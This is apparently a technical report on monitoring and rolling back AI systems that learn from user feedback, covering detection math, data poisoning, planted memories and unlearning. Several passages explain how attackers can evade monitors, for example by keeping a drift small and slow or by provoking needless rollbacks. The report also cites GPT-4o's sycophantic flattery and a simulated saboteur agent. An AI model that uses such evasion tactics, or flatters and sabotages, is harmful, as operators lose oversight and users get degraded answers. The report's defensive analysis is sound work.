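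OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday, 27 April, after two days of monitoring early use and user feedback. It changed the system prompt that night and began the rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

Loading different weights can be much faster. Dzhulgakov, whose company Fireworks helped Cursor train Composer 2, said in the Sequoia Capital interview that they could usually send updated weights to a distant data centre in under a minute, and that the servers then paused for about 30 seconds to load them. Cursor used the same technology for its live updates. A service the size of ChatGPT has good reasons to move more slowly, but precautions, rather than copying files, probably took up most of the 24 hours.

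OpenAI took two to three days to detect the problem, a short time compared with the two to three months between its updates. If a system updated every five hours, the same delay would allow another 10 to 14 releases, each trained partly on people's responses to a faulty version. Detection time also depends on the kind of fault. The Grok episode lasted 16 hours, probably because anyone could see its antisemitic posts, whereas the flattery from OpenAI's model appeared in private conversations and many people enjoyed it.

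### False reports to Gmail

Gmail provides the clearest operator report of deliberate attacks on user feedback. Gmail users can report a message in their spam folder as "not spam", and these reports help train the filter. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports that Google regularly saw some of the most advanced spammer groups mark huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" to try to move the boundary between what the filter accepts and what it blocks. Presumably the spammers had sent these messages to accounts they controlled.

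Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. If that period lasted two to three months, they came every two or three weeks on average. Spammers have a strong financial motive, so other services may face fewer attacks. But an operator should expect repeated attempts if someone can make money by manipulating its feedback buttons.

Bursztein does not report how many false reports the spammers sent, how often Google retrained the filter or how quickly it noticed. He also does not say whether any of the four attempts got more spam through. The case shows that people attack feedback systems on a large scale, but it does not show how fast a filter drifts under such attacks.

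His first recommendation is to stop a small group from supplying much of the training data. An operator can cap the number of reports it uses from each person or give each further report less weight. Suppose a person's first report counts fully, the second counts half, the third a third, and so on. Then 200 reports from one account count as about 5.9 full ones, and a lone user could never realistically reach a weighted total of 200. A hundred users could reach it with four reports each. At 20 reports a day per user, that would take 4.8 hours, compared with 2.4 hours without the weighting.

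This defence works well against one person with one account, but much less well against a group or a person with many accounts. Bursztein acknowledges that limiting each account encourages attackers to create fake ones, and describes a busy black market in accounts and internet addresses.

Google's other precautions apply to the trained filter. Before releasing a new version, an operator can run it on the same traffic as the old one without acting on its decisions, and investigate when the two versions' decisions differ too much. It can also require the new version to classify a fixed collection of normal messages and known attacks correctly. These checks can catch a poisoned filter even if nobody noticed the false reports. However, a fixed collection only protects the behaviours it covers, as OpenAI found when its release tests did not cover sycophancy.

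Gmail also combined several systems, including one based on senders' reputations and two kinds of classifier. Spammers who mistrained one system would still have had to get past the others.

Bursztein advises giving attackers as little information as possible about how the system responds to them, and giving it as late as possible. His advice is about people who test which messages get past a filter, but the same reasoning applies to poisoning, where updates every five hours let attackers check their progress almost five times a day.

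Attackers also use feedback against other people. In 2017 a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings to push down the CNN app in Apple's and Google's app stores. Some attackers buy fake likes for innocent people's posts, hoping the platform will punish the owners, so a penalty based on suspicious praise can be as easy to abuse as one based on complaints. Bursztein recommends that operators check whether feedback is authentic and combine it with other evidence before penalising anyone.

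### Published times

Of these operators, only OpenAI has published both a detection delay and a withdrawal time, and its case involved no attackers. Google described real attacks but gave no times. The table's interval for GPT-4o is an average over the model's first year.

| System | Update interval | Detection delay | Withdrawal time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, 2025 | 1.5–2 hours | Not published | Not published |
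| Composer, March 2026 | About 5 hours | Not published for either faulty reward | Not published |
| Grok 4.20, early 2026 (weak sources) | About a week | Not published | Not published |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | 2–3 months | 2–3 days | Prompt change the same night; rollback about 24 hours, starting the next day |
| Gmail's spam filter, 2017–18 | Not published | Not published | Not published |

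## How often to monitor

How often an operator should test a feedback-updated system depends mostly on how user input reaches it. Changes from training arrive only with a new version, so the operator should test for them before each release. Posts, search results and memories can change answers at any time, so the operator also has to sample live answers continuously.

Practitioners have not agreed on a schedule. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects questions from three workshops that the US standards agency NIST held in 2025. Participants asked how often to monitor, whether time or events should determine this, and "Does continuous really mean continuous?"

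### Before and between releases

A weekly test would suit neither of the update intervals in the earlier examples. If a new version came out every five hours, the test would skip about 97% of versions, and a campaign that took 5 to 7.5 hours could affect the public for days before the next test. It would check the same weights about 13 times if versions came out every three months. Testing each version before release avoids both problems, and any change the test catches never reaches the public. Systems like ByteDance's recommender update every few minutes, too often for a full test before each update, so their operators have to rely on continuous checks.

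Tests of the weights can't detect changes that come through the context channel. Grok could pick up a hostile tone in its next reply, and Doubao cited a planted post within an hour. To catch such changes, the operator has to run test questions on the live service with search and memory switched on. The operator should also check a random sample of real answers, because users ask about things its staff never thought of. This sampling reduces users' privacy, which Rao and colleagues list among the barriers to monitoring.

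Some checks are cheap enough to run every hour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that requests a single token from a model and records the probabilities the model gave to the possible tokens. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods. The researchers checked 189 publicly offered model services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. The method can show that a model has changed, but not whether it got worse. An operator could use it to confirm that the version it approved is the one running.

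### How many test questions an alarm needs

A probe is a fixed kind of test question that the operator asks each version of the system to see whether a particular behaviour has changed. Statisticians measure the delay before an alarm in samples, so its length in time depends on the sampling rate. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) gives the example of a delay of 60 samples, which is two months at one sample a day and one second at 60 samples a second.

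Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's answers to probes are normally bad, and the operator wants to know soon if the rate rises to 3%. A standard method called CUSUM (short for cumulative sum) keeps a running score:

> bad answer: add ln(0.03/0.01) = 1.10

> good answer: subtract ln(0.99/0.97) = 0.02

The score never goes below zero, and an alarm sounds when it reaches a threshold. At the normal rate, 100 probes add 1.10 and subtract 2.02 on average, so the score keeps returning to zero. At a rate of 3%, they add 3.30 and subtract 1.98, a net gain of 1.32, or 0.0132 per probe. This average gain is the amount of information each probe gives about the change.

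A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but real alarms slower. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) gives the standard result. If the threshold is the logarithm of the desired number of probes between false alarms, the actual number is at least that large on average, and:

> probes needed ≈ ln(probes between false alarms) / information per probe

A threshold of 13.8 gives one false alarm per million probes, and at that threshold a rise to 3% takes about 1,050 probes to detect. The table assumes 500 fresh probes for each five-hour version, spread evenly over time, and a service that gives 100,000 answers an hour.

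| Bad answers rise from 1% to | Information per probe | Probes needed | Time | Extra bad answers before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.0011 | 12,600 | More than 5 days | 63,000 |
| 3% | 0.013 | 1,050 | About 10 hours | 21,000 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 96 | About 1 hour | 8,600 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 9 | About 5 minutes | 4,200 |

At this rate of testing, a false alarm would come about once every 14 months. Making false alarms ten times rarer would take only a sixth more probes. (The threshold is also cautious. An operator who tuned it by simulation to give exactly one false alarm per million probes could detect the two smallest rises after roughly 5,400 and 600 probes.)

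If the operator runs all 500 probes before each release, a rise to 3% would typically set off the alarm during tests of the third changed version, after the first two had already reached the public. Only a rise to about 4% or more would typically set it off in time to stop the first changed version from being released. An operator that updates every three months can easily run 12,600 probes before a release, so it can catch much smaller changes before they reach the public.

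All of this assumes that the answers are independent. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) explains why this is hard to justify for a deployed chatbot: users adapt to earlier answers, search sources change and tools create feedback loops. Probes can also overlap. If the 500 probes are 50 questions in ten wordings each, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, they are only as informative as about 90 independent probes. Detecting the rise to 3% would then take more than two days instead of ten hours. An operator that ignored the overlap would also get more false alarms than it planned for. It can reduce the correlation between answers by writing new questions for each version and taking at most one real conversation from each user.

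Monitoring also requires judging which answers are bad. If an automated judge catches every bad answer but also flags 2% of good ones, detecting the rise to 3% would take about 2,500 probes instead of 1,050. If the judge misses subtle harm, as the filter in Williams and colleagues' experiments did, monitoring could fail to detect the drift at all.

### Why patient attackers prefer small steps

The last column of the table shows why an attacker might choose a small change. A rise to 1.5% is a quarter the size of a rise to 3%, but it continues twelve times as long before the alarm goes off and produces three times as many extra bad answers.

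*Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) analyses an attacker who knows how often the detector is allowed to give false alarms and chooses the size of the change accordingly. If the change is small enough, the detection delay grows in proportion to the interval between false alarms rather than to its logarithm. The detector then takes about as long to raise a real alarm as a false one, which makes it nearly useless.

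An attacker can also exploit the detector's settings. In the example above, CUSUM is tuned to detect a rise to 3%. If the true rate rises to only 1.5%, every 100 answers add an average of about 1.65 to the score and subtract about 2.01, so the score still tends to fall, and the alarm may not sound for a very long time. An attacker who keeps the rate below about 1.8% is fairly safe. The operator can run several scores at once, each tuned to a different size of change, but this causes somewhat more false alarms.

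### Comparing with a trusted version and the previous one

Suppose an attack raises the bad-answer rate by 0.1 percentage points per version. Each version would then give, on average, half a bad answer more per 500 probes than the one before, which nobody would notice. After 20 versions, or about four days, the rate would have risen from 1% to 3%, and comparison with a fixed version from before the attack would show ten extra bad answers per 500 probes.

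*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) examines the same difficulty in a simulated group of five AI agents that learned by asking each other questions. One agent was a saboteur that eventually gave a planted reply 75% of the time. The monitor compared the group's behaviour with the previous 200 steps. When the saboteur reached its full rate within 10 steps, the monitor raised repeated alarms. When the saboteur took 800 steps, the group mostly stayed within the monitor's limits, but the honest agents ended up less accurate.

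The monitor failed because it treated recent behaviour as normal. Once a lasting change fills the whole comparison period, an alarm is no more likely than before the attack. Helm and colleagues show that CUSUM has the same weakness if the operator keeps updating its baseline from recent data. A fixed baseline avoids this, but in their simulation it raised repeated alarms when the agents were only learning about a changing world. They conjecture that no monitor can both ignore all legitimate learning and catch every attacker.

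An operator can still use both comparisons, checking each new version against the previous one to find which update introduced a sudden change and against the fixed one to find slow drift. Legitimate learning conflicts less with the fixed version on questions whose right answers never change, such as whether a program should check a website's identity. The operator can hold those answers to the fixed version and have people review changes in the other answers. The fixed version has to be clean, though, because an attacker already active when the operator chose it would have shaped the standard for all later tests.

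### Testing by topic

NIST (2025) distinguishes poisoning that makes a model worse at everything, which standard performance measures usually reveal, from poisoning aimed at a few cases, which it calls "notoriously challenging to defend against". General benchmarks are therefore poor at detecting targeted poisoning, and scores barely changed in Hillel and colleagues' attacks. Users' approval can also mislead, as it did in OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering version of GPT-4o.

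Grouping probes by topic helps a great deal, even without extra probes. Suppose an operator spreads its 500 probes per version evenly over 1,000 topics, and an attack raises the bad-answer rate on one topic from 1% to 50%. The overall rate rises only from 1% to about 1.05%. An operator tracking a single score for all topics would need about 150,000 probes, or two months, to detect the attack, even with a carefully tuned threshold.

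If each topic has its own score, the alarm goes off after only about nine probes of the affected topic. Each topic is probed every ten hours, so detection takes about four days. The overall rate of false alarms stays the same because each score receives only a thousandth of the probes. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) reviews methods for monitoring many series of measurements at once.

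Four days is still slow when the system updates every five hours. An operator could test sensitive topics, such as medical advice or computer security, more often than the rest. If the operator ran ten probes per version on each of 20 topics, a change of this size would typically trigger the alarm before the first changed version was released.

### Watching the feedback itself

Feedback can reveal an attack before the model changes, because the hostile ratings have to arrive first. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends looking for sudden surges of positive feedback on niche claims, for example that the United States was founded in 1777. It warns that manipulation spread across many users over a long time is hard to detect without tools built for analysing feedback. Other warning signs are many new accounts rating the same topic, repeated wording in the prompts, and votes that arrive together.

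Suppose a topic normally gets five ratings a day, arriving independently. Twenty or more in one day would happen by chance about once in three million days, so a simple daily limit would catch a hundred users who submitted 200 ratings in 2.4 hours. Patient attackers could try to stay under the limit by adding only five ratings a day for 40 days. But CUSUM also works on counts. If it were set to give one false alarm per topic every million days, it would detect the increase from five to ten ratings a day after about a week, when the attackers had supplied only about 36 of their 200 ratings.

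Real ratings are less regular than this. A news story can send thousands of honest people to the same obscure topic on the same afternoon, so when an alarm goes off, the operator should hold back the ratings and check them.

Detecting a hostile rating from its content alone is much harder. *The Alignment Illusion*, a 2025 study of poisoned preference data for image generators, tested detectors set to flag 5% of clean preference pairs. They caught at most 8.6% of the poisoned pairs, compared with 5% for random flagging. *SAFER* (2025) breaks a reward model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, then uses them to find the preference pairs with the most influence on safety. It notes that most research on poisoned preferences focuses more on demonstrating attacks than on detecting or correcting them.

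A third approach is to use a training method that tolerates some false ratings. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) notes that earlier robust methods for stored preference data were mostly designed for random errors or shifts in the data. Random errors partly cancel out, but attackers' ratings all push in the same direction, so a method that tolerates 5% random errors may not tolerate 5% of ratings coming from attackers.

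Links between accounts may reveal more than the ratings do, especially when attackers spread their ratings over many accounts. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined a live blockchain system in which accounts rate AI agents, and identified groups of fake reviewers by their shared funding sources. Removing their ratings often left an agent with no valid ratings. A chatbot operator could face the same problem on obscure topics, where nearly all the ratings may be hostile. It would then need to pay people for reliable ratings or leave the topic out of training.

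### Topics nobody thought to test

One objection to testing by topic is that nobody can list every topic. Even a thousand probe sets would miss a newly invented animal and most little-used software libraries, and attackers have good reason to choose subjects like these.

The operator can find some of the missing topics in the feedback, since people who want to change what a model says about an invented animal usually have to rate answers about it. The operator can then write probes for any topic with an unusual pattern of ratings and run them on the next version before release. This method would miss feedback that looks harmless but causes damage elsewhere, like the praise for safe answers in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments.

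Limiting each account's influence, as Bursztein recommends, also leaves more time for these checks. If only one rating per account per topic counts each week, a hundred users need at least a week to supply 200 ratings on one topic. Giving new accounts little or no weight at first makes it harder to get around the limit with extra accounts.

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems* (2008) turns this idea into a guarantee. Its algorithm, the Influence Limiter, gives people more influence as they provide informative ratings, and it caps the total damage an attacker can do, whatever ratings they submit. The cap holds even if no one predicts which item the attacker will target. The algorithm is harder to apply to a chatbot, because the operator needs a reliable way to tell which ratings were informative and may not have one for obscure claims.

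This protection also reduces the influence of honest users. A summary published by IGERT, a US research training programme, describes a proof that any recommender able to withstand n fake accounts must, in the worst case, discard about log n information from each genuine rater. Because the loss is logarithmic, protecting against a million fake accounts discards only about twice as much information as protecting against a thousand. But a genuine user who rates only a few items may end up with almost no influence.

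### What the rules require

The EU AI Act has the most direct requirements for systems that keep learning, but they cover only "high-risk" systems. Article 15 requires providers to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that a system's biased outputs influence its future inputs. It also calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, under a documented plan. Neither article sets a testing interval.

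The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. A general chatbot or a shop's recommender would normally fall outside both groups.

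In the United States, makers of medical devices can get advance approval for future changes. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them, and what effects they may have. Once the FDA has reviewed the plan as part of the device's application, the maker can introduce those changes without a new application for each one. This would suit a device that updates often, because the maker must choose its tests before seeing the feedback that will shape the next version.

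NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks also lists defences against poisoning, including cleaning the training data, recording where it came from, and differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect a model but can make it less accurate. NIST describes the document as voluntary guidance.

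## How to design a rollback

An alarm is of little use if the operator has no earlier state to restore. Restoring old weights is only part of a rollback, because user input also remains in the data that trains the next version and in the text the system reads. The operator has to start saving copies of all three before an attack.

### What to save

| What to save | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
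| Weights of past versions | The operator has no clean model to return to |
| Training state | The operator can serve the old model but cannot resume its training exactly |
| Reward model | A reward model fitted to hostile ratings teaches the restored model the same behaviour again |
| System prompt and code | A harmful instruction stays in place, or old weights run with instructions written for a newer model |
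| Stored memories, with the source of each | Planted memories keep changing answers |
| Search index, with the date and source of each page | Planted pages keep appearing in answers |
| Feedback log, with the date, account and version rated | The operator cannot tell which ratings to leave out of the next training run |

Under the strict definition in *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026), a restorable checkpoint includes the weights, the state of the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts them) and its schedule, the position in the training data, and the state of the random-number generator.

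Memories, the search index and the feedback log need different treatment from the weights. Restoring them from copies made 17 days ago would also delete everything honest users had added since. The operator can avoid this by deleting individual entries instead, but only if it recorded where each one came from.

Restoring an old state can also bring back old faults. Grok's antisemitic posts began when a code change revived instructions that xAI had stopped using. A restored model lacks any safety fixes made after it was saved, and may contain traces of data that people have since asked the operator to delete. It should therefore pass the current release tests before it goes back into service.

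### Why old weights are not enough

If each version trains on all the feedback so far, restoring old weights only delays the drift, because the next training run uses the same hostile ratings. A system that trains only on fresh feedback, as Composer did, avoids this unless the attackers are still active or the operator reuses the old log to recover lost improvements.

Cleaning most of the log may not help much. Schoepf and Foster (2024) note in *Potion* that any poison the operator misses can bring the planted behaviour back when the model is retrained. In experiments described in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, 1% of the training data was manipulated, and retraining failed to remove the effects even when the researchers deleted 80% of the manipulated examples.

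Something similar could happen with chatbot ratings. If attackers supplied 1,000 hostile ratings and the operator found 80% of them, 200 would remain, as many as Hillel and colleagues used in their main experiments. Deleting all feedback on the affected topic from the attack period is therefore safer than deleting only the ratings that look hostile. For a topic that normally gets five ratings a day, this would delete about 85 honest ratings over 17 days.

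Planted memories are a separate problem because they are stored outside the weights. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) showed that outside content could make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store false memories about a user, and that an assistant could use such a memory after the original content was gone. Changing the model is not a reliable fix, since *MemSecBench* (2026) found that every combination of agent software and model it tested was vulnerable to memory attacks.

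Deleting a poisoned entry may leave its content in other entries, since a memory system can summarise it or link it to them. An operator therefore needs to record which memories each memory came from, as well as its outside source. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) surveys ways of keeping such records. *MemoryDojo* (2026) found that the success of poisoning varied substantially between memory systems.

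### How many versions to keep

To undo a campaign completely, the operator needs a version from before it began:

> old versions needed = (length of campaign + time from its end to its discovery) / update interval, rounded up

The second term equals the detection delay if the behaviour changes just as the campaign ends. If the behaviour changes earlier, the detection delay overlaps with the campaign, and using the whole delay gives an overestimate, which is safer than an underestimate.

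Suppose a campaign lasts 14 days and the operator discovers it three days after it ends. The operator has to go back 17 days, or 408 hours. With updates every five hours, that is 81.6 intervals, so the operator needs 82 old versions besides the one in service.

| Update interval | Old versions needed to go back 17 days |
|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 272 |
| 5 hours | 82 |
| 1 week | 3 |
| 3 months | 1 |

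Slower attacks require the operator to keep more old versions. Undoing the previous section's campaign of 200 ratings over 40 days would require 207 old versions at the five-hour interval if the operator noticed it three days after it ended. No retention period covers every possible campaign, so the operator has to choose the longest campaign it wants to be able to undo.

Small models need little storage. One version of a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights takes 16 gigabytes, so 82 versions take 1.3 terabytes. For a model with a trillion weights, 82 versions take 164 terabytes. Copies that include the training state can be three times as large or more, because common optimisers store two more numbers for every weight.

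The operator can save space by keeping fewer old versions. For example, it could keep every version from the last three days, one a day from the two weeks before that, and one older version, for a total of about 30 instead of 82. In the worked case, the newest clean version could then predate the campaign by up to 24 hours instead of five, so the operator might lose about four more updates' worth of learning from honest users.

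Bringmann, Doerr and colleagues (2013) studied which saved copies to delete when a rollback might need to reach any past moment, in *Online Checkpointing with Improved Worst-Case Guarantees*. With k copies over a history of length T, the ideal gap is T/(k + 1). No schedule can keep the copies evenly spaced at all times, because a new copy can only record the present. For k below 60, Bringmann and colleagues found schedules that always keep the largest gap under 1.55 times the ideal, and they proved that with many copies no schedule can always keep it below about 1.3 times the ideal.

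Twenty copies spread over 17 days would therefore have gaps of at most about 30 hours. If the same 20 copies covered a year, the gaps could reach 27 days. A rollback usually needs recent versions more than old ones, so it is better to keep recent copies closer together.

### Rebuilding a version without the hostile data

An operator that has kept the log can sometimes rebuild what it lost. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) repeated training runs with selected examples removed. In the largest test, which removed a random 5% of the examples, the resulting model exactly matched all 2.8 billion weights of a comparison model from a separate run.

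This kind of rollback requires a clean earlier checkpoint and a record of which examples were in each batch, in what order, and with which random seed and learning rate. The operator has to keep that record from the start. Abdullah X also needed identical software and a single graphics chip, a much simpler set-up than a large commercial model uses.

How much training the operator has to repeat depends on when the bad examples entered it. If 200 are scattered at random through a run, the first appears on average 0.5% of the way in, so the operator has to repeat nearly everything. Removing a recent campaign takes much less retraining. In the worked case, the operator would repeat at most 82 rounds, which would take about three and a half days if each round took an hour to compute.

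Replay works less well for live reinforcement learning. Once hostile ratings have changed one version of the model, honest users rate answers that a clean model might not have given. Those ratings remain in the data even after the operator deletes the hostile ones.

Simpler systems avoid this difficulty. Chatbot Arena calculates its scores from the full record of votes, so it can delete hostile votes and recalculate.

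### Speed and completeness

| Remedy | Speed | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the service | 35 seconds after a decision, for OpenAI's research jobs | Every cause of the problem, and users without a service |
| Pause learning | Immediate if the operator can cancel the next release | The change already in service |
| Patch the prompt | The same night for GPT-4o | The changed weights and the hostile data |
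| Restore a version | About a minute and a half to send and load weights; about 24 hours for ChatGPT | Hostile entries in the log, memories and search index |
| Delete suspect data and retrain | One round, or as many as 82 in the worked case | The effect of any hostile data the operator missed |
| Machine unlearning | Up to 10% of the original training compute in tests | Often much of the poison's effect |

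The operator can use fast remedies to limit exposure while it prepares a slower, more complete one. It can pause learning and patch the prompt within hours, then restore a clean version, and then spend days working out which feedback to delete.

How long a rollback takes also depends on whether engineers can reach the controls. In July 2025, OpenAI deployed a faulty code change that disrupted one of its models and ChatGPT search. According to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search*, the incident lasted 55 minutes from the start of the deployment, and search errors were high for about 35 minutes.

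An outage in December 2024 took much longer to fix. OpenAI reports that a change to its monitoring software disrupted all its services for more than four hours. According to a summary on besthub.dev, an alert reached engineers three minutes before the products began to fail, but they could not quickly undo the change through the control system. Neither outage involved drift, but the second shows that early detection does not guarantee a quick rollback.

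OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a separate, central mechanism that the company later built to stop models in its research systems. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It is meant to keep working when other systems fail, and if it goes down itself, the models' output stops too. That is a sensible default for research jobs, but in a public service with hundreds of millions of users, it would make the safety system an attractive target for attackers.

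### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular training data without retraining the model from scratch. If it worked reliably, an operator could remove an attack's effects and keep everything the model had learned from honest users.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and the 355-million-weight version of the language model GPT-2. They gave each method every poisoned example and up to 10% of the compute used in the original training. No method matched retraining without the poisoned examples across all the attacks.

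How well the methods undid the poisoning depended heavily on the type of attack. In one test, 1,250 poisoned images, 2.5% of the training set, reduced the classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Further training on clean images raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% from retraining. Gradient ascent, which tries to reverse the model's training on the poisoned examples, reduced it to chance. Further training on clean images usually failed against poison aimed at particular images.

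Most of the methods also did well on a common privacy audit, which checks whether someone can tell that an example was in the training data. An operator who relied on that audit could wrongly conclude that the poison was gone.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. Poisoned examples move the weights further than ordinary ones, so undoing their effect takes more training than the budget allows. They also move the weights in a direction that clean examples barely affect, so more clean training does little to reverse the change. Experiments on simple models supported both ideas. The second reason fits the evidence from chatbots that honest ratings on other subjects do little to dilute an attack.

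Later work has not overturned the main result. *MUBox* (2025) also found that success at removing known poison varied with the attack's type and setting. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers use the term "unlearning" too loosely, cites the failures as evidence that a model can keep a behaviour after supposedly unlearning the data behind it.

One exception comes from *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, where a method called SSD removed a simple backdoor when the researchers knew only 10% of the manipulated data. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight methods, including SSD, and attribute their worse results to stronger attacks. Schoepf and Foster's improved version of SSD reduced a model's accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the original.

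The most promising method for an operator with saved versions comes from Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*. They train an old checkpoint on only the unwanted data, measure how its weights change, and subtract a multiple of that change from the current model:

> repaired weights = current weights − α × (old version after training on the unwanted data − old version)

The setting α controls how much to subtract. One test used models trained on false statements about well-known people and things, and checked whether the repair restored the models' earlier knowledge. The method often did better than existing ones. It could work even with a checkpoint from hundreds of billions of tokens before the unwanted data, though closer checkpoints worked better. This is another reason to keep at least a few old versions.

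However, the tests used documents and facts rather than ratings, and the researchers knew exactly which data to remove. Unlearning also saves less for an operator with frequent checkpoints, because its main benefit is avoiding retraining from scratch and this operator only needs to repeat the last 17 days.

### Quarantine and staged release

An operator can also quarantine feedback before training on it. In the worked case, the operator discovers the campaign on day 17, so a 17-day quarantine would have kept all the hostile ratings out of training. A seven-day quarantine would have let in the ratings from the first ten days and reduced affected versions from 82 to about 48. A three-day quarantine would have let in nearly all the hostile ratings.

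These figures assume that the operator finds the campaign by examining the ratings. If the operator looks only at the model's answers, a quarantine delays both the change and its discovery, and the same ratings eventually enter training. Quarantine works best with the checks on feedback from the previous section. One of those checks would catch the patient attackers after about a week, so a slightly longer quarantine would keep all their ratings out of training.

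Quarantining ratings for a week could be a serious drawback for a system like Composer, because each rating would then describe a model about 34 versions old. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on such old responses increases the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps users. The delay would matter much less for a chatbot updated every three months, since most of its feedback is already weeks old when training begins.

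Staged release also limits exposure, by giving a new version to a few people first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Internal use can reveal problems that tests miss. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI restored limited staff access to a model in July 2026 after a pause. Monitored use had exposed behaviour that the company's earlier tests had not caught.

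A small group that receives a new version first provides little feedback. If a live-training system needs three hours of feedback from all its users, collecting the same amount from 1% of them would take 300 hours, or 12.5 days. The operator could give the new version to more people after a few hours, but slow-acting problems would then have less time to appear before the wider release.

Dates in the feedback log can help even when the operator cannot identify hostile ratings. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) assumes that attackers can submit any amount of data but cannot backdate it. Its defence trains separate models on data from different periods and combines their predictions by vote. With nine models, each trained on a different week of data, a 14-day campaign can affect at most three. If all nine would have agreed without the attack, the six unaffected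 models still outvote the other three.

Wang and Feizi designed this voting method for tasks with a fixed set of answers and tested it on sorting news headlines into 41 categories. Voting is harder to apply to a chatbot that writes free text, and running nine models takes much more compute than running one.

### What a rollback costs

Most of what a rollback discards was learned from honest users' feedback. If hostile users supplied 2% of the feedback over the 17 days, the other 98% came from people trying to get something done. The operator can recover part of what was lost by retraining on the cleaned log, but until then users have an older and probably worse model.

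Some users will prefer the version that was withdrawn. People in OpenAI's A/B test liked the flattering GPT-4o, so complaints after a rollback do not prove that the rollback was a mistake. The complaints may still be reasonable, because people adapt their prompts and working habits to a particular version.

Attackers can exploit these drawbacks by provoking an unnecessary rollback. If the operator restores an old version at every alarm, a conspicuous burst of 200 false ratings might be enough to erase 17 days of learning. Attackers can also use deletion requests. *Hard to Forget* (2021) showed that users can plant data and later ask for its removal to make unlearning slow and expensive. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes requests designed to manipulate the model itself.

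The best protection is a first response that causes little disruption and is easy to reverse. Holding back the suspect ratings has almost no downside, and pausing all learning for a day means missing about five updates. The operator can then run new test questions on the affected topic and restore an old version only if the answers have changed. OpenAI uses a similar approach for long-running agents. Its monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue after a false alarm.

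### Who decides, and when

An operator should agree on triggers before an incident, when nobody is defending a particular release. Scatter Lab was still defending Luda three days before it withdrew the chatbot. The following scheme is a suggestion based on the cases and methods above:

| Trigger | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual feedback on one topic | Hold back the ratings and write new probes | Automatic |
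| A new version fails a probe | Block the release | Automatic; a named release manager can overrule it |
| Fresh probes confirm a change in the live service | Pause learning and restore the newest version that passes | The engineer on duty |
| Severe public harm, such as hate speech | Switch off the affected feature | The engineer on duty, without further approval |
| Evidence of a long campaign | Restore a version from before it began and clean the log, memories and index | A named senior manager, with advice from security staff |

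The December 2024 outage showed that the engineer on duty needs working access as well as permission. Regular drills can test that access. Staff would restore an old version on a small part of the service, check that it passes the current tests, and record how long each step took.
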